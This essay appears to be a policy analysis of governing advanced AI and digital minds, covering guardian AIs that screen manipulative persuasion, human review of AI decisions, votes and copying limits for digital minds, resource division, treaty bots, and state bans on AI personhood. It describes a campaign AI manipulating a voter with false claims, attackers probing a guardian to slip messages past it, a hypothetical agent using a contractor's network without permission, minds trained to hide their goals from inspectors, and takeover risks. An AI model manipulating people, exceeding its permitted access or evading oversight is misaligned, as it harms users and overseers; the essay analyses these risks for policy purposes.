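Bostrom and Shulman also want stronger standards for informed consent, particularly for changes that would remove a person's wish to reverse them. They suggest that a saved earlier copy of a digital mind could review such a change and veto it. Biological humans have no saved copies, but the law could make them wait before an irreversible decision. EU consumers already have 14 days to cancel most online purchases. Since the effect of a single conversation with an AI mostly fades, a month's delay might remove much of its influence. A delay would not help against an AI companion that renewed the pressure every day.

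### How a guardian might screen a message

Suppose a campaign's AI writes to a voter who is still undecided about the tax on data centres. It says that the tax would eliminate 400 jobs in the area, that a neighbour's electricity bill has not risen since the nearest data centre opened, and that a petition against the tax closes tonight. It adds that the voter, who watched their brother lose his job, must know what those 400 families would go through.

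The guardian holds the message for a few seconds and checks each claim against sources outside the campaign. It finds that 360 of the 400 jobs are temporary construction work. The neighbour's bill has stayed the same only because of a fixed-price contract, and the average local bill has risen by 6%. The petition is open for another two weeks. The voter never told the campaign about their brother, so the campaign must have bought that information or inferred it.

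The guardian then shows the voter the argument with these corrections next to it, and mentions that the message left out what the tax would pay for. It replaces the sentence about the brother with a short explanation, which the voter can click to read the original. The voter asks the campaign whether 40 permanent jobs are worth the higher bills. The campaign's AI replies that the data centre also supports 150 jobs at local suppliers. The guardian finds good evidence for this and passes the reply on without comment.

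The guardian would have done its job even if the voter still decided to oppose the tax. If it had weakened the argument about suppliers because its owner supported the tax, it would have been trying to persuade the voter too. The false deadline was easy to deal with because nobody has a legitimate interest in it. Deciding which omissions to mention is much harder, because every argument leaves something out and a guardian could slant a debate by choosing which omissions to point out.

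### Whether anyone can define and prove manipulation

Ordinary persuasion also uses emotion, flattery and selective facts, so a vague ban on manipulation could cover nearly all advertising or almost nothing. Lawmakers could ban specific tactics, such as false deadlines or an AI companion that pretends to suffer when a user cancels. Companies would invent new tactics, so regulators would still need a general rule, but they would not have to argue about the definition of manipulation in every case.

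Proof is difficult because nobody can observe what a particular person would have done otherwise. Suppose that a company gives 100,000 randomly chosen users a companion that encourages borrowing, and 5,000 of them take out an expensive loan. Among 100,000 similar users with a neutral companion, 3,000 do. The design probably caused about 2,000 loans. But any one borrower has only a

(5,000 − 3,000) / 5,000 = 40%

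chance of being among the people it affected, which would not satisfy a court that asked whether manipulation was more likely than not. A regulator with access to the company's records could show the overall effect without identifying the victims. Manipulation bans are therefore likely to work better if regulators can bring cases on behalf of groups, and if companies have to keep records of such tests.

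### Protection as censorship

A government that could ban manipulative speech might use that power against its critics. Guardians could be even more dangerous, since a state that controlled everyone's guardian would control what everyone read. In the United States, such laws might also violate the First Amendment. In May 2025, at an early stage of a wrongful-death case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

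Bostrom and Shulman argue that free speech would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which restrict how billionaires and corporations can use their money in politics. The comparison supports limits on the scale and methods of persuasion, but not on the viewpoints expressed. The risk of censorship would also be much lower if people could choose their own guardian AI, see everything it had withheld and switch it off.

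If people can choose their guardians, they might also choose ones that shield them from the truth. Bostrom and Shulman expect that if accurate AI systems reject a group's central beliefs, some believers will demand AI that agrees with them. Users already tend to give higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. A law could require guardians to reveal what they had filtered out, but people could still choose not to look at it.

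### Who protects people from the guardian

A guardian would know what its user fears, whom they trust and which arguments work on them. A company that sold both the guardian and advertising would have a conflict of interest. Lawyers and financial advisers often have a legal duty to put their clients first. The law could give guardians' makers a similar duty and ban them from taking payments from anyone who wants to reach the user. Inspectors could send test messages to check whether a guardian treated both sides of a debate equally.

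Honest guardians could also fail. Suppose one blocks 99.9% of manipulative messages. An attacker who buys a copy can test messages on it in private, and after 1,000 independent attempts has a

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

chance of finding at least one that gets through. The same message might then work on everyone who uses that guardian. Using guardians with different weaknesses, and updating them often, would limit the damage.

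People could also come to depend on a guardian, which would give its maker power over them. The guardian should explain its objections so that people learn to notice the same tricks themselves, and users should be able to take their records to a rival guardian. A guardian would still be less trustworthy than a person's own judgement, but judgement alone is a poor defence against an AI that makes claims faster than anyone can check them.

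### When a person only approves what an AI suggests

A human decision-maker may lack the time or confidence to disagree with an AI. Suppose a benefits officer must review 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. If the AI gets 5% of them wrong and the officer notices one error in ten, the officer will approve nine of the day's ten mistakes. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) warned that under the Commission's proposed changes, human intervention could become a formality in decisions about employment, credit and access to services.

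The Uber ruling shows that courts can refuse to accept a token review. Employers and regulators could measure how well people review decisions by planting some known to be wrong. If the officer catches only 2 of 20, the agency needs to give them more time or fewer cases. The AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to overrule them and be aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. But these rules will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

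If an AI makes fewer mistakes than a benefits officer, having a person decide every case could leave more people without benefits they are entitled to. A right to appeal to a person with enough time and authority to change the result would often be better than a quick human check of every case. It would cost less and focus human attention on the decisions that someone thinks are wrong.

An appeal works only when a decision affects an identifiable person who can object. If a minister spent a week reading an AI's summaries and then signed a budget that the same AI had drafted, Article 22 of the GDPR would give nobody the right to ask for a human decision.

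## Rules on votes, copies and property

A right to appeal protects people from particular decisions, but it does not determine who writes the laws or owns the economy. If digital minds gained rights, people would need rules on how many votes copies of a mind get, how fast new minds may multiply, and how to divide what the economy produces. People could also refuse to grant those rights, or to build such minds at all.

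### A test for fairness

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging each rule by asking whether people would accept it for themselves if they had the same abilities as digital minds. They imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Some would have far more children than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Since that society would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, similar limits on digital minds may be fair. A rule that gave digital minds less only because they run on silicon would fail the test.

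The test works best for emulations, which have human motives. One critic of Bostrom and Shulman's proposals argues that ideas such as rights and consent developed among evolved creatures and fit badly when a designer has chosen what a mind wants. In the critic's example, a Senate campaign trains AIs to argue for its candidate on social media, and they keep posting long after the candidate has lost. People would rather be silenced than suffocated, but to a mind trained only to post, being silenced might feel as bad as suffocating. Human ideas about free speech give little guidance in such a case. Bostrom replied that analogies probably work poorly here, but that reasoning from first principles might go wrong just as often.

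The criticism is especially serious for voting. Elections are supposed to let each person's own interests count, but a campaign bot's vote would only repeat its maker's preference.

### Why counting comes first

Nobody can share out votes or limit copies without first deciding what counts as one digital mind. *How to Count AIs*, which Salib and Goldstein wrote with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, gives an example set in 2030. Someone asks Claude to speed up their home internet. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out a group of small models to look for nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the AIs has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the AI that approved the connection. The 18 Claudes could count as 18 agents,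 since each had its own task and memory, or as one, since they began as identical copies and worked towards the same goal.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the law can fine or reward the agent itself. A licence or a tax might need only thin identity, but voting would need thick identity, because a vote belongs to the voter, not the voter's owner.

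Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate. The AI manager that held the certificate could give other AIs limited permissions. It would have a strong reason to choose them carefully, because if it trusted an AI with different goals, it could lose the money and compute it needed for its own goals. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of resources. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent, however many copies worked inside it.

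A-corps are a promising way to decide whom to sue, but they would not work for elections. A thousand copies with one goal have little reason to split into a thousand companies if they only want to manage their money well. If every A-corp had a vote, they would split up to get more votes.

### Sharing votes

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if every running copy of an AI had a vote, the minds that multiplied fastest would end up with most of the power. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

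The law could make anyone who copied themselves share their one vote with the copies. A woman who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so she could not win an election by copying herself. Most people would probably accept this rule when they copied themselves. Thirty years later, the copies might have different jobs, friends and opinions, and it would seem much less fair for each to have a thousandth of a neighbour's influence. Each copy's share could increase to a full vote over 18 years, the time a child in most countries waits to vote, but then the law would also have to limit how many copies anyone could make.

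The rule also assumes that the creator has a vote to share. A company has none, so minds it designed from scratch would get either no vote or a full vote each. If each got a full vote, the company could avoid the rule by making a million slightly different minds instead of a million identical ones.

### A human chamber or veto

Humans could instead keep a chamber of parliament that only they elect and that must approve every important law. Similarly, under Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, key decisions in its Assembly need support from both unionists and nationalists. Such a rule protects a minority however small it becomes, and it doesn't require agreement on how many digital minds there are.

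A veto limited to a few subjects, such as human property, incomes and territory, passes Shulman and Bostrom's test, because people who chose not to copy themselves would want this kind of protection from people who did. An unlimited veto would be less fair and would probably fail the test, because people could use it to block laws against abusing digital minds.

Vetoes can also paralyse a government. Northern Ireland had no working executive from 2017 to 2020, or from 2022 to 2024, because either of its two largest parties could bring it down by leaving. Digital minds that think a thousand times faster than people would find delay harder to bear, since a week's debate in the human chamber would feel to them like 19 years. If they also staffed the courts and the police, the veto would hold only as long as they were willing to wait.

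### Separate territories

Another proposal is for each group to govern its own territory. In the most ambitious version, people would keep the Earth and digital minds would have the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could still visit and work in human territory but could not vote there, just as foreign visitors cannot vote in most countries.

The comparison with visitors is fair to a digital mind that has a home elsewhere, but much less so to one built in a Paris data centre that has worked there ever since. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and have no say in government. These countries show that a small minority can keep political control while others do most of the work, but the workers may have little protection. The arrangement lasts partly because the state can deport anyone who challenges it, and people might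 not have that power over digital minds.

Dividing territory could also make people weaker over time. Bostrom and Shulman note that the overwhelming majority of resources, even within the Solar System, lie in outer space. They expect that a society with access to those resources could quickly dwarf one without it, and could then easily coerce it. They want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that stops states from claiming territory beyond Earth. If people gave up space in return for keeping the Earth, they would need a way to ensure that their much stronger neighbours kept the agreement.

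### Limits on copying

Limits on copying would deal with both incomes and votes by slowing how fast digital minds multiply. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring anyone who wants to create a mind to pay a bond large enough to meet its needs, or having governments issue a fixed number of permits.

If a digital mind costs $100 a year to run, and the bond earns 3% a year above inflation, the bond would have to be

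$100 / 0.03 ≈ $3,333.

Each new mind would then have an income for life, so it would not need a share of the public fund. But the bond would do little to protect elections. In 2020 Joe Biden's combined lead in the three closest states he won was about 43,000 votes. Bonds for that many loyal digital voters would cost about $143 million, which many billionaires could afford.

Permits for creating digital minds would protect elections better because they limit numbers directly. If governments issued 8 million permits a year, the number of digital minds would take 1,000 years to reach 8 billion, even if nobody shut one down. Governments would have to ration the permits, perhaps by lottery, to stop the rich from buying most of them.

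A reproduction limit that treats everyone identically is hard to write. If each mind, human or digital, could create one new mind a year, the limit would affect few human families, but the digital population could double every year. If each could create only one every 30 years, the digital population would take 30 years to double, but a human couple could have only two children in that time. The law would therefore need stricter limits for minds that can reproduce in seconds. Shulman and Bostrom's test allows this because the limits would differ based on how fast minds can reproduce, not on what they are made of.

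Enforcement would be the hardest part. Someone could copy a digital mind without anyone noticing, so Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to be able to monitor any hardware capable of running one, including private computers. They want this partly to protect digital minds, which an owner could otherwise imprison or abuse in secret. Their proposed digital inspector, which would forget everything except evidence of a crime, would make the monitoring less intrusive. The monitoring would still have to cover almost every powerful computer in the world, because a single hidden one could produce copies for all the others.

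Bostrom and Shulman also suggest giving illegal copies less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them. This would remove much of the motive, but it would penalise the copies for something their creator did. Similarly, under China's one-child policy, many children whose parents had broken the rules could not get the registration they needed for school and health care. Withholding only the vote from the copies and fining their creator heavily would be less harsh.

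Permits also could not cover every copy of every AI system, because companies already start and stop huge numbers of copies for tasks that take minutes, like the 17 extra Claudes in the internet story. The law would probably have to exempt copies that had no rights, which would give companies another reason to build minds that did not qualify for rights.

### Dividing wealth

Shulman and Bostrom's best-known proposal concerns property. They compare three ways of dividing all resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the third is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it could also be more than 90% as good for people as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If the economy grew a millionfold,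 the human part would be

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

times today's whole economy. World output is now about $14,000 per person a year, so with the same population each person would have about $1.4 million a year.

The bargain would leave people much poorer if they accepted it too early. If the economy had grown only a hundredfold, 0.01% of it would be 1% of today's output, or about $140 a year per person. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold for the human share to equal today's output. At one doubling a year that would take just over 13 years, and people would need a guaranteed minimum income until then.

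The size of the 0.01% share also depends on what is being divided. For the Earth's land, it is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Timor-Leste. But the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so if the division covered the whole Solar System, people could keep the entire planet and still have less than 0.01% of the sunlight.

Even 0.01% would be more than an equal share for 8 billion people if there were more than 80 trillion minds in total. With fewer minds, people would get less than an equal share. Shulman and Bostrom defend giving people a privileged share by comparing it with the support societies give to elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison with elderly and disabled people is the most convincing, since most people expect to grow old and anyone could become disabled.

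Bostrom and Shulman later listed other possible minimums. One would give every person at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. For 8 billion people, that adds up to 0.0008%, less than a tenth of the 0.01% share. Another would give the people alive when digital minds arrive control of a significant part of all wealth, such as 10%. Bostrom and Shulman consider this less clearly justified. It would also be much harder to present as a small concession, since 10% is a thousand times the 0.01% share.

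### Who would enforce the division

The critic who doubted that human rights fit digital minds likes the bargain in principle, and points out that it would be a good deal for people even if the digital minds were not super-beneficiaries and only wanted to make paperclips. But it is hard to make a deal that both sides can know will last, because once digital minds had 99.99% of all resources, they could easily take the rest.

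Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives, want to preserve the arrangement, and design their successors to want the same. Humans would not have to defend their share, because most of the beings who could take it would want them to keep it.

Even if it is ethical to choose what minds want in this way, their support would have to survive a great many redesigns. If each new generation kept 99% of the previous one's support, half would be gone after 69 generations, which would take less than six years if developers released a new version every month. Designers could avoid this drift by copying the minds exactly, but the copies might not cope well with a world very different from the one their designers knew.

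Bostrom and Shulman also propose "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrusted each other could build one together, but this would fail if one side hid a flaw in it that the other could not detect. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let the more skilled side inspect it, but this would fail if the less skilled side could not build a capable enough bot. People will probably be the less skilled side eventually, so they would have to build their bot while they could still understand it.

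Treaty bots that could permanently protect a minority could also be used to keep a tyrant in power forever. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several groups in society to jointly supervise any AI police or military force. People would still be at the mercy of an army they could not defeat, though its designers would have given it strong reasons not to turn against them.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

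Some American states are trying to prevent these problems by refusing AI legal personhood, without which it could not own property or vote. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had done so by 2024. Utah's law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, bars any government body in the state from granting or recognising personhood in AI, including the kind that companies have. The ban also covers land, bodies of water and astronomical objects.

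Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms and machines from the legal definition of "person". It passed 93 to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists chatbots on ballots, robot chief executives and deaths linked to AI companions among the sponsors' reasons.

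Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to bring back some of these ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Missouri's bill would declare all AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, according to the official summary of *HB 1746* (Missouri House of Representatives). Ohio's bill is partly meant to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it (Evans, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025).

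A law can pursue the sensible aim of keeping humans responsible for their AI without declaring what every future AI will be like. The Regulatory Review notes that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. It suggests making legislators vote again after ten years, or whenever a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

The bans do badly on Shulman and Bostrom's test. Ohio's bill, as quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". This seems to include whole brain emulations, so someone who uploaded their mind could lose legal personhood in Ohio even if they felt and thought exactly as before. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* adds that Idaho and Utah have declared embryos to be people. One argument for this is that embryos have the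 potential to become people, and some AI systems might have that potential too.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, accept that today's AI should remain property, but think treating every future system as an object would make the law incoherent, for example when people wanted to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. They tentatively favour recognising a small class of very humanlike systems as natural persons. They warn against starting with corporate personhood as a cautious first step, because the law has no way to upgrade a corporation into a natural person.

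The bans may be easy to avoid, too. An A-corp would be owned by humans and run by an AI, so a court might decide that the company was a legal person but the AI was not. If Delaware allowed such companies, Utah would have to decide whether to let them do business in Utah. None of these laws would stop a company or a minister from leaving decisions to an AI that was legally property.

### Not building such minds

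The surest way to avoid sharing power with digital minds is not to create them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

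OpenAI's leaders prefer limits that can move. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

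(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became much more powerful.

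Limits on ability are useful against an AI that could overpower people by itself, but even if ability could be measured perfectly, they would not replace limits on numbers. An emulation of an ordinary person is no more intelligent than that person, so a trillion such emulations could comply with a ban on superintelligence and still outvote everyone else.

A ban on self-determining minds would address the problem of votes and property more directly. It would wrong no existing digital mind, because nobody has yet built one, though it would disappoint people who hoped to upload themselves. But inspectors would have to find out what a mind wanted, which its maker could train it to hide. Legislators would also have to decide what to do with a mind built illegally. Deleting it would punish it for its maker's crime, while giving it a vote and the right to multiply would encourage others to break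 the law. Legislators could instead let it live and own property, but forbid anyone, including the mind itself, to copy it.
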